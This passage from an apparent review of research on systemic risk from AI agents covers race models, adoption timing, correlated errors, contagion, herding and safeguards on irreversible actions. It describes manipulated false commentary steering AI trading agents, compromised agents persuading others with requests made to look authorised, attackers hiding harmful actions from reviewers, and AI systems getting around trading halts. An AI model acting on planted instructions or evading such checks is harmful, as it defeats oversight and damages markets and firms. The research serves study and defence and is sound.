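| Only the externality, with a prize that ignores speed | 12% |
| A common rule, which removes both | 6% |

Making the firm pay for all the harm it causes was enough in the single-firm example, but not in Gan's model, where a lab that takes into account all the hazard it adds still wants to beat the others. The common rule also lengthens the dangerous period from 18 to 69 months by cutting research to 0.06 per cent of computing power, nearly halting it.

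These numbers depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest to match his assumption that racing labs put half their computing power into research. The importance of the contest depends partly on that choice and on which force is removed first, and it shrinks if the starting danger is 25 per cent instead of 75. The ranking in the table is more informative than the percentages.

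Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. In large enough markets, firms in their model race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. A firm that cannot stop its rivals faces the danger whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on the race, though a wish to keep out new competitors could also explain it.

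All these race models involve a single prize or a disaster that ruins everyone, and most sales of AI agents involve neither. A company can buy a coding agent from one developer this year and from another the next. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study the timing of deployment more directly and find that a first-mover advantage can cause premature release, which is more likely when firms' technologies are alike. If that is right, relying on a few foundation models may lead firms to release earlier, as well as making their systems fail at the same time. But they also find the opposite distortion, in which firms delay release to learn from their rivals' experiments without paying for them.

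Competition may even improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that buy access to the same language model and compete for customers. Accidents raise a firm's costs through lost reputation or penalties, so a safer firm can undercut its rivals. The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The language model's supplier may invest too little, because it receives only part of the value its safety work creates for the firms.

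Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the firms using the model pay for its accidents. His result is therefore most convincing for cases such as a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad advice to its own customers, who can complain and leave. It is much less convincing for harm to third parties, because a firm gains no advantage over its rivals by preventing a loss that none of them pays for. His finding about the supplier is more worrying for systemic risk, because a fault in the shared model affects every firm using it at once.

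### The case for slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a promising technology that may prove dangerous. In their model, each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology might cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is larger the more capable the technology has become.

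In the model, nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In one illustration, the initial chance is 20 per cent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance that one is still to come falls to about 13 per cent after ten years without a disaster and about 8 per cent after twenty. A planner should let a sector switch to the new technology when the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with it if it proves harmful. Sectors with the least potential damage therefore adopt it first, and adoption usually accelerates as confidence grows.

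Acemoglu and Lensman suppose that half the sectors could not switch back to the old technology and that damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because it makes a disaster more damaging, and because much higher output later makes the loss from a short delay relatively small. When potential damage is small compared with output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

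The delays are long in large part because the illustration assumes that the new technology is at first no better than the old, so early adopters would take a risk without any gain. Under the formula, no sector switches for roughly 18 years in the slower-growth case and 9 in the faster one. If the new technology began more than 25 per cent better, the safest sectors should adopt it at once. Many buyers of AI agents evidently believe that they gain something immediately, and if they are right, 40 years is far too long a delay for the safer uses. The reasoning about which sectors should wait would still hold.

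In this model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too early because they count only their own share of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage its firms ignore would correct both errors, but a regulator would need to know a lot about each sector to set it. A simpler rule that bars the most dangerous sectors from adopting the technology until a fixed date can still be better than no rule.

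### Learning through use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much the model's results depend on this assumption. He instead assumes that people discover harms only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

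A two-period example shows the difference. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it also does damage of 50 in each period. Using it for one period has an expected value of 10 − 15 = −5, so a planner who could learn nothing would never adopt it. The outcomes over both periods, ignoring discounting, are as follows.

- If a period of full use shows whether the damage is real, and people can then stop, there is a 70 per cent chance of collecting 10 in the second period. That is worth 7, so adopting at once gains 2 overall.
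- If a laboratory could settle the question during the first period while nobody used the technology, waiting would gain 7.
- If people cannot stop once they have started, full adoption loses 5 in each period, or 10 in all, and the planner should not adopt.

Faster adoption is best when people can learn only through use and can reverse the adoption later. When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that an optimistic planner should hold back, while a somewhat pessimistic one may still gain from limited adoption to learn. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption might help people learn, but leave this case to future work.

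Gans argues that laboratories are good at finding direct effects, such as a drug's toxicity, but poor at finding effects that depend on how people respond. A test can show whether a chatbot writes essays, but not how schools will change once every pupil has one. Systemic risk from agents is largely of the second kind, because it depends on how systems run by many firms affect each other.

Developers such as OpenAI make a similar case for iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems to the public instead of waiting until they seem finished. Users find faults that internal testers did not think of. Small steps let institutions adapt while the systems are still fairly weak, whereas a developer that waited for years might present the public with a far larger jump in capability. The practice also resembles Collingridge's proposed remedy for his dilemma, as long as the steps are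 small and reversible.

Delay can also do harm. In the single-firm example, society should wait because testing saves 40 and early release is worth 25. If early release were worth 45, perhaps because the agent helped doctors catch a disease sooner, society should release at once. A fully liable firm that still gained only 20 would wait, so full liability can make a firm too cautious when much of the benefit goes to others. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability. He does not treat this as a reason to abandon liability, because he also finds, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, that liability after the fact works better than advance restrictions in many situations.

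Iterative deployment limits harm only if the developer is willing to stop. The planner in Gans's model ends adoption as soon as the harm is known. A firm racing competitors may have reason to explain the harm away, and it keeps the revenue while some of the harm falls on people who never agreed to the experiment. Some developers have paused or restricted releases, but it doesn't follow from the models that developers will do so whenever it is needed.

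### Use that can stop and damage that cannot

Gans treats harm as something that continues while people use the technology and stops when they give it up, as do Acemoglu and Lensman. That assumption fits misinformation or lost learning in schools, but not a cascade, which may do most of its damage before anyone can react. PocketOS could have stopped using its agent within minutes, but that would not have brought back the database. For failures like this, whether firms can undo what an agent did matters more than whether they can withdraw it, and a policy of rapid adoption followed by correction is much less appealing.

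Wide use is also often unnecessary for learning. In Gans's model, adoption at 5 per cent gives only a 5 per cent chance of discovering a harm. But if a fault affects one user in a thousand, independently, and a product has 100,000 users, releasing it to 5 per cent of them has a more than 99 per cent chance of revealing the fault. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage. This is more cautious than the full adoption his model favours when use is reversible, and it suits AI agents better.

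Small experiments miss faults that emerge only at scale, where systemic risk is greatest. A fault that arises when thousands of agents compete for the same servers will not appear among fifty, however long they run. Waiting will not reveal it either, unless someone uses the time to look for it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another race model, takes the rate of safety learning as given, and its limitations section lists investment in safety research as the natural extension. The value of a delay for finding such faults depends on whether anyone can model or simulate large numbers of agents before they are deployed.

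## Mathematical models of how failures spread

Existing models of large groups of agents use mathematics from portfolio theory, epidemiology and the theory of bank runs. Most describe one kind of cascade and the quantity that determines whether it stays small. Hardly anyone has measured these quantities for agents in real use, so the models are more useful for choosing what firms and regulators should measure than for estimating how likely a disaster is.

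### Common faults

Across many agents, unrelated errors largely cancel out, but shared errors do not.

Let *N* be the number of agents. Each agent's error has variance σ², the average squared distance of the error from its mean. The correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by *N*². There are *N* variances of σ² each and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, so

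variance of the average = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero. The second term, ρσ², does not contain *N*, so the total cannot fall below it however many agents are added.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) estimated the variance floor for language models in a trading task. A single model had a variance of 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48.

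| Number of agents | Variance with ρ = 0.48 | Variance if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Unlimited | 0.0100 | 0 |

Going from 10 agents to 100 barely reduces the variance. Even an unlimited number of these agents would reduce it only as much as about two independent ones.

The formula also applies to the thousand firms that each have a one per cent chance of losing a database in a given year. If the failures are independent, the number of losses has a standard deviation of about 3 around its average of ten. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to about 32, and a correlation of 1 raises it to about 100.

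*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve, uses expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, to measure how bad a bad year is. Variance alone does not show this. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance of a shock that costs every agent 1 unit, on top of unrelated losses that average 0.15. In a very large fleet, the shock is present in three fifths of the worst 5 per cent of cases, so the average loss in those cases is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with 0.18 over all cases. Without the shock, the average loss in the worst cases would be 0.15, because unrelated losses average out across a very large fleet.

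Using several models lowers the floor on the variance of a fleet's average error only to the extent that the models' errors differ. Ross and colleagues split each agent's error into a part shared by agents from the same model family, a part shared by all agents because they face the same circumstances, and a part unique to that agent. Suppose these parts account for 40, 20 and 40 per cent of the variance. In a very large fleet, the floor is then 60 per cent of a single agent's variance with one family, 40 per cent with two equally large families and 30 per cent with four. It never falls below 20 per cent, because adding families doesn't remove the errors that all agents share, such as those caused by a false news story they all read.

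### Contagion

An error that passes from agent to agent spreads widely only if each failure causes, on average, more than one new failure. Suppose each agent feeds its output to 8 others on average, and an error has a 10 per cent chance of passing along each connection. Each failure then causes an average of 0.8 new ones. The first failure leads to 0.8 others, those lead to 0.64, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 failed agents.

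When the average number of new failures each failure causes, β, is above one, this sum no longer converges. Nagaraj and Lee use a standard result for large random networks, in which a large outbreak reaches a share *S* of the agents that satisfies *S* = 1 − e^(−β*S*). The term e^(−β*S*) is the chance that no failing agent passes the error to a given agent.

| Chance of passing on an error | New failures per failure | Result of one initial error |
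|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 1.7 agents on average |
| 10% | 0.8 | 5 agents on average |
| 12% | 0.96 | 25 agents on average |
| 15% | 1.2 | A large outbreak reaches 31% of the network |
| 20% | 1.6 | A large outbreak reaches 64% of the network |

Because of the steepness near the threshold, a firm would have to know the chance of transmission accurately enough to tell 12 per cent from 15. Even at 15 per cent, an initial error has only a 31 per cent chance of starting a large outbreak, and otherwise it dies out after a few agents. A firm could therefore see five errors in a row die out, which has a probability of about 15 per cent, and wrongly conclude that its network is safe.

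In this model, the number of connections matters as much as the chance of transmission, while size alone does not affect the threshold. At a 10 per cent chance of transmission, a network with an average of 8 connections per agent becomes dangerous if that average rises above 10, even if no individual agent gets worse. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect networks to become larger, faster and denser as AI systems replace people in them.

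Separating the agents into isolated groups limits the damage. If a firm divides them into ten groups but each agent still has 8 connections inside its group, an error with a 15 per cent chance of passing along each connection can reach 31 per cent of one group, or about 3 per cent of the whole network. If half of each agent's 8 connections were to other groups and the firm removes them without replacing them, each failure causes only 0.6 new ones on average, and the average outbreak is 2.5 agents. The 3 per cent limit assumes that the error starts in one group, so an attacker who starts in all ten can still reach 31 per cent of the network.

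Separation can also miss the messages agents exchange, which a compromised agent can use to persuade another to act by making a request look authorised. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, each failure causes 0.8 new failures through technical connections and another 0.4 through messages. The total of 1.2 puts a network that looked safe above the threshold of 1. Adding the two numbers assumes that an agent persuaded to take a harmful action then spreads the problem through both channels. If it can pass on only the persuasive message, whether failures keep spreading depends only on the larger number, 0.8, and the network stays safe.

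Checks between agents lower the chance of transmission, and even imperfect checks can be enough to prevent large outbreaks. When the chance of transmission is 15 per cent, a check that independently catches half the errors on each connection cuts the average number of new failures caused by each failure from 1.2 to 0.6. But if all the checks run on the same model and have the same blind spots, they all catch the same half of possible errors and miss the other half. The errors they miss still cause an average of 1.2 new failures each, so large outbreaks remain possible even though the average across all errors is again 0.6.

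The model treats an agent as either failed or sound, which suits a malicious instruction better than a gradual loss of accuracy. Hammond and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, in various styles, and tested how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. Correct answers fell gradually from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, with no single rewrite marking the point of failure.

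### Herding

In a bank run, each person's decision depends on what they expect others to do. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) adapts a standard model of such situations to a market of human and AI traders. Each trader either runs, by selling or withdrawing, or stays. The system's resilience, θ, is the share of traders whose departure would cause a crisis. A trader who runs gets 0. Staying costs *c*, and pays a larger amount, *b*, only if there is no crisis. Each trader has a slightly inaccurate estimate of θ and runs if that estimate is below a cut-off.

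A trader whose estimate is at the cut-off cannot tell whether the others are more or less pessimistic, and so treats every possible share of runners as equally likely. The chance that the share is below θ is then θ. Staying is worth *b*θ − *c* on average, which is zero when θ = *c*/*b*. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, a crisis occurs whenever θ is below 40 per cent, even though a system with a θ of 39 per cent would have survived if everyone had stayed.

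AI enters the model in three ways:

- **Better information.** More accurate estimates do not change the 40 per cent. They make traders agree, so almost nobody runs just above the threshold and almost everybody runs just below it. There are fewer needless withdrawals in good times, but a crisis arrives more suddenly and is more complete.
- **Shared information.** If traders rely heavily on the same public signal, the same level of resilience can produce either calm or a run, depending on what they expect of each other. AI systems trained on similar data may be prone to this, but Danielsson and Uthemann do not calculate how similar they would have to be.
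- **Speed.** People may fail to get out in time, while AI traders always succeed. If a share *p* of human attempts succeed and a share μ of traders are AI systems, the threshold is (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ].

With *c*/*b* at 0.4 and *p* at 0.6, the threshold is 24 per cent without AI traders, 32 per cent when they make up half the market and 40 per cent when they make up all of it. The system therefore has to be more resilient to avoid a crisis when there are more AI traders. A failed withdrawal does not drain the system, so slow traders protect it unintentionally. This part of the model is not specific to AI, and a banking app that let people withdraw faster would have the same effect.

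The same structure appears in deposit runs, which Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned about in November 2026. Here, staying means leaving money in the bank. Software that moves savings automatically would let a larger share of withdrawals succeed in time. The model would predict little change for fully insured deposits, because their owners lose almost nothing by staying. The danger is greater for company accounts above the insurance limit.

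One of Danielsson and Uthemann's remedies is for central banks to commit in advance to lending automatically in a crisis. If AI traders know that support will arrive once prices fall by a certain amount, they have less reason to run. The two researchers also warn that AI systems may anticipate trading halts and find ways around them. This is compatible with their remedy, because traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins, whereas those who expect support can wait for it.

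Herding can also arise among agents that have no model in common. In Nagaraj and Lee's account, each agent copies some of its peers' behaviour, so its losses rise with their average losses. If each agent takes on half of that average, a shared shock does twice the damage. Copying a fixed share only amplifies existing shocks, but if agents copy each other more under stress, the copying itself becomes a common fault. When the share rises from 10 to 60 per cent in a stressed state that occurs with a 3 per cent probability, the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases is 0.29, compared with 0.17 overall. Nagaraj and Lee call this increase in copying under stress a conjecture, because no experiment has tested it.

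Stephen Cecchetti and colleagues name five relevant features of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2025), a report by the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees risks to the EU's financial system. The features are monitoring challenges, concentration and barriers to entry, model uniformity, overreliance and excessive trust, and speed. The models capture some of these much better than others. Model uniformity raises ρ, concentration leaves more firms dependent on one component, and speed raises the crisis threshold. None of the models quantifies excessive trust. Danielsson and Uthemann discuss it only in words, arguing that AI earns trust on routine decisions and is then least reliable in a crisis, for which there are few past examples.

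### Overload

Overload has a threshold too. Suppose ten data centres each run at 85 per cent of capacity and share the work of any that fail. After one failure, the other nine run at 94 per cent and customers notice nothing. After a second, the remaining eight would have to run at 106 per cent, so they fail as well. Spare capacity is expensive and seems unnecessary until the second failure. The calculation assumes constant demand, but agents that retry failed requests would increase it.

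### Irreversible actions and monitoring

Nagaraj and Lee also ask which safeguards work against a harmful action by a single agent. They adapt a formula banks use for loans, writing expected harm as probability × severity × blast radius.

The probability of a harmful action depends on how many steps the agent takes before anyone checks. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 1.2 per cent after 12 steps and 63 per cent after 1,000. Severity is the size of the damage multiplied by the share that nobody repairs. If people detect 80 per cent of harmful actions in time and can repair 90 per cent of those, they recover 72 per cent of the damage, leaving 28 per cent. Blast radius is how much the action can reach. It was very large at PocketOS because the access token had blanket authority.

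Multiplying the averages of three risk factors can badly understate the expected loss, because the same event may worsen all three. An attacker can make a harmful action more likely, hide it from the people who would repair the damage, and widen the agent's access. In one simulation, multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, while the true figure was $1,775. Attacks occurred in 3 per cent of all sessions but made up 98 per cent of the worst one per cent of sessions.

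For an irreversible action, such as a payment that nobody can recall, the repaired share is zero. Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection and repair then cannot bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Suppose a firm will accept an average loss of $2,500 in its worst one per cent of sessions, but irreversible payments of at least $50,000 occur in about 0.59 per cent of sessions. Those payments alone raise that average to nearly $30,000. Better detection and repair of other losses cannot change this, so the firm has to prevent these payments or make them rarer.

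The proof assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the assumption deserves more scrutiny than the algebra. It is reasonable if an alert arrives only after a payment has gone through, but wrong if a reviewer sees the payment while it is still pending. Nagaraj and Lee's first simulation includes such a reviewer, who blocks 90 per cent of the harmful actions examined, and more review reduces irreversible losses in that simulation. Some losses remain because reviewers have limited capacity and miss some harmful actions. The chance of a loss stays at about 0.066 per cent per session, or about 660 losses in a million sessions.

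A later result in the paper, on monitoring over time, rests on a similar assumption, which Nagaraj and Lee call commit-exogeneity. Under it, the chance of an eventual disaster depends only on how often irreversible events arise, whatever the monitoring policy. The practical lesson is that checks on irreversible actions need to come before the action takes effect, not that monitoring is useless. Requiring a separate authorisation for such actions counts as prevention in their terms and would have applied to the deletion at PocketOS.

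For a fleet, they find a second remedy, which is to reduce the share of agents exposed to the same shock. In their example, halving that share lowers the average irreversible loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases from 0.30 to 0.16. A staged release reduces the share exposed to a faulty update, if the fault appears before the update reaches the whole fleet. If agents can persuade each other, a third remedy is to limit which agents may message which others.

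### Accidents outside the models

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three types of failure. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and collusion is undesirable cooperation, such as pricing agents keeping prices high. They also identify seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has), and weaknesses in multi-agent security.

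This scheme puts both common faults and contagion under network effects, although they need different remedies. Two agents with the same flaw can fail together without interacting, so their goals don't explain the failure. A bank run also fits awkwardly, because each depositor wants to protect their own money but all would prefer no run. The taxonomy is more useful for identifying what the models omit. None of the cascade models described above includes, for instance, agents that bargain with each other or competition that gradually selects for more aggressive agents.

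The American sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable, though perhaps rare, in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that small faults can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand at the time. The second is tight coupling, which means that steps follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene. Safety devices may not help, since each adds parts that can interact with the rest.

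The loss at PocketOS has some of this character. A login problem, a forgotten token and a deletion command that asked for no confirmation were each fairly harmless alone, and nine seconds left no time to respond. Tight coupling has rough counterparts in the models, such as the spare capacity of data centres, but interactive complexity has none. A model can include only the connections its builder knows about, so a firm's estimate of 0.8 new failures per failure leaves out any connection missing from its own diagram.

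Perrow's theory is hard to test, because people often discover how complex a system was only after it has failed. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control found that some organisations ran complex, tightly coupled operations for years with very few serious accidents. Those organisations relied on constant training and long experience of a fairly stable system. Firms whose agents change with every model update will find that hard to copy.

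### The missing measurements

The estimate of ρ from Ross and colleagues is the closest thing to a measured value in any of these models, and it describes seven language models in invented trading scenarios. Nobody has a comparable figure for coding agents or for agents that handle payments. Nobody knows the average number of connections between deployed agents, the chance that an error passes along a connection, or the share of deposits that software could move without asking the owner. Nagaraj and Lee call their paper preliminary and chose its parameters for illustration. They say the main unsolved problem is estimating such quantities from real deployments.

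If agents at fifty firms failed on the same morning, the cause could be a shared model, an error that passed between them, or agents copying each other. Each cause needs a different remedy, but a simple count of failures would look much the same in all three cases, so more incident data would not be enough by itself. To tell the causes apart, investigators would have to change one thing at a time, for example by cutting the connections between some of the agents and seeing whether they still fail together.

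## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers have run controlled experiments on groups of agents, both in artificial markets and on shared tasks.

Such experiments can show that a mechanism is possible, and sometimes what triggers it. How often it operates in a real economy and how much damage it does there remain unknown, because the researchers decide what the agents read, whom they can contact and how large a part they play. Most experiments also leave out people who would respond to the agents' behaviour. A fund manager who noticed that automated traders had mispriced a share would trade against them, and a bank whose agents lost money would rewrite their instructions or switch them off.

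### Whether different models act alike

Ross and colleagues at MIT and Harvard based their estimate of the variance floor on how seven language models traded an imaginary share in 64 scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between the share's price and its true value, its recent price movements, its volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, the researchers averaged five answers per scenario, estimated how strongly its trades responded to the price gap, and subtracted that response. The remainder reflects how the model reacts to everything else. If two models' remainders are highly correlated, the models tend to deviate together, both buying more or both selling more than the price gap alone would predict.

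The seven models form 21 pairs, and the correlation was higher in pairs of more capable models. Capability and having the same maker together accounted for about 48 per cent of the variation between pairs when Ross and colleagues measured capability by users' ratings of chatbot answers, and 58 per cent when they used an exam-style test. Having the same maker made no statistically significant difference.

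The evidence for a link with capability is weaker than it looks, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model shifts six data points, and the sample is closer to seven observations than to 21. Weak models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with every other model, whatever makes the strong models agree. Ross and colleagues list exam scores of about 35 per cent for two models and between 72 and 88 per cent for the rest, so one or two weak models could account for much of the trend.

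There is even less evidence for the finding about makers. The list contains eight models, two from each of four companies. If the seven models in the experiment come from that list, only three of the 21 pairs had the same maker. Three pairs are too few to show that a common maker doesn't matter.

The remainder may not be an error either, since a sensible trader pays attention to analysts as well as to the price gap, and two sensible traders will often agree. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such agreement becomes dangerous when the analysts are wrong. They also cite larger studies of plain mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found roughly 60 per cent agreement on incorrect answers, and *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that agreement on errors rises with capability. These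 studies make the trend more believable than seven models could, though they tested single answers to fixed questions, not agents whose actions affect each other.

### A market with false news

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single stock over 100 rounds. The stock's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 about a third of the way through and fell to 90 after another third. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. Each AI trader saw the recent prices, its own cash and shares, and an imprecise estimate of the true value. The price rose when traders tried to buy more shares than they tried to sell, and fell when they tried to sell more.

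Without misleading news, AI traders made the market work better. The tracking error, the average distance between price and true value, fell steadily as the share of AI traders rose. When all the traders were AI, it was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The order matched how aggressively each model traded on the gap between price and value. Copies of one model are about as alike as traders can be, but their similarity did no harm here because they were all right.

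In a further experiment, every AI trader read the same eight pieces of market commentary in each round. In the neutral version, the commentary mixed ordinary good and bad news, and the AI traders still kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. In the false version, all eight pieces claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. The more AI traders there were, the further the price moved from the true value. When all the traders were AI, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

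With neutral commentary, every order from an AI trader pushed the price towards the true value. With false commentary, 68 per cent of the Gemini model's orders did so, as did 54 per cent of Haiku's and 42 per cent of those from Sonnet, the most capable of the three models.

This is good evidence that agents which stabilise a market when given sound information can destabilise it when given false information. It is less clear how much of the damage came from the agents' similarity. Ross and colleagues did not run a version in which different agents read different false stories, so the experiment can't separate the effect of false news from the effect of all the agents reading the same news. The commentary also included an instruction, so the result is partly a test of obedience. There was no human comparison, and people who read eight unanimous reports might have sold too. Because each market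 contained copies of only one model, the experiment does not show how correlation between different models would affect prices.

Ross and colleagues ran the first market five times for each setting and the one with commentary three times. Those runs are probably enough to detect a fivefold effect, but too few to rank the models or find rare outcomes. If a crash happened in one run in ten, three runs would include no crash 73 per cent of the time.

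Because the simulation had only one asset, it could understate the risk. In a real market, a falling price can force indebted investors to sell their other assets, which spreads the fall. The simulation could also overstate the risk, because its only other traders acted at random, whereas real markets include investors who don't read the same commentary and would buy a share that had become cheap.

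### Why agents can act alike without copying

An experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, seems to point the other way. They tested whether language models herd, which they define as ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. Both are economists in the Federal Reserve System, and Lee also co-wrote, with Nagaraj, the paper on fleets of agents. They used language models to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 financial professionals and published in 2009.

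The traders trade an asset that starts at 50 and turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or abstain. Hansen and Lee replaced the traders with 32 AI agents and averaged the results across four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro). In this version, traders have no financial reason to herd, because the price already reflects what earlier trades reveal. The agents followed their own signal in 61 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 per cent for the professionals.

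In another version, there is only a 15 per cent chance that the asset's value has changed. Traders who receive a signal know that the value has changed, but whoever sets the price does not. The price therefore reacts too slowly to each trade, which can make copying other traders profitable. The detailed results are in Hansen and Lee's (2026) slides for *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*.

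| Decision when copying can pay | Professionals | AI agents | AI agents with guidance on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed one signal, abstained on the other | 20% | 3% | 22% |
| Copied the majority whatever the signal | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal, without copying a majority | 6% | 0% | 12% |
| Abstained whatever the signal | 17% | 0% | 0% |

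The professionals rarely herded either, copying the majority in only 6 per cent of decisions in this version and 5 per cent in the other, so most of the difference between people and AI agents comes from people who abstained or acted on only one of the signals. The models also differed widely from one another. In the version where herding never pays, Llama 3 followed its signal 98 per cent of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so less often than the professionals.

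The agents' restraint came from poor reasoning. In one round, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had abstained, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 on average after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it decided to buy after a good signal and sell after a bad one. It ignored the four purchases, which suggested that other traders had received good signals. Given those purchases, the asset was worth 96 on average after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so the agent should have bought either way.

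When Hansen and Lee explained to the agents how to make the best decisions, copying the majority rose from zero to 47 per cent, and the average expected payoff almost quadrupled. They treat this guidance as a stand-in for the tuning that financial firms would probably do. If so, competition may end the models' tendency to avoid herding. Such herding is rational for each trader, but Nagaraj and Lee point out that it is no safer for the system, because profitable and foolish copying do the same harm by their measure of worst-case losses.

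Small changes in presentation also affected the agents' decisions. When green stood for good news and red for bad, the agents followed the signal in 99 per cent of decisions. That share fell to 51 per cent when Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, and in a quarter of decisions the agents bought on bad news or sold on good. If many firms' agents share a quirk like this, an unusual data format could mislead all of them on the same day.

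Hansen and Lee's finding is compatible with that of Ross and colleagues because the two experiments gave agents different kinds of information. Suppose that 100 agents each trade on the signal they receive, without copying one another. If each agent's signal is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 70 agents will trade correctly and the majority will almost never be wrong. If all 100 receive the same signal, they will all be wrong together 30 per cent of the time.

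Hansen and Lee gave each agent a separate signal and explicitly left the risk from shared models for others to study. Ross and colleagues gave all agents the same commentary. Real trading agents would have both private and shared information. A bank's agent may know about client orders that rivals' agents don't, but all of them can read the same news within seconds. The danger depends largely on how much weight agents give to each kind of information, which neither experiment measures.

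More recent work casts doubt on the models' independence. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected hardly any errors, while small models kept much of their independence. It attributes the difference to the more persuasive explanations that capable models give each other. Hansen and Lee's agents saw only one another's trades, not their arguments, and the four models in that study date from 2024 or early 2025.

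Simulated markets also give conflicting results on whether AI traders cause price bubbles. Hansen and Lee cite work by Henning and colleagues (2025) in which AI traders priced assets close to their true value. *Machine Spirits* (2026) instead concludes that markets with such traders can behave in many ways, that bubbles are hard to predict, and that agents seeking the highest earnings may make prices more volatile.

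### Errors between agents on the same task

Agents that work together, for example to write software, pass messages and partial results to each other, so one agent can build on another's mistake. The best-known catalogue of failures in such groups is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the catalogue sorts failures into 14 types, based on more than 1,600 annotated records of agents at work in seven software frameworks.

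These types of failure fall into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a count based on just over 200 records. Poor specification of the task or the agents' roles accounted for 42 per cent of the failures, misalignment between agents, such as misunderstood messages, for 37 per cent, and inadequate checking of results for 21 per cent. Most of the failures therefore began with the design or the final checks rather than between agents. These are shares of observed failures, so they don't show how often groups of agents fail.

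Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone will not remove all these failures, because even capable individuals fail in a badly designed organisation. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the study, covering 150 tasks, in which clearer roles and better coordination did not solve the problem either.

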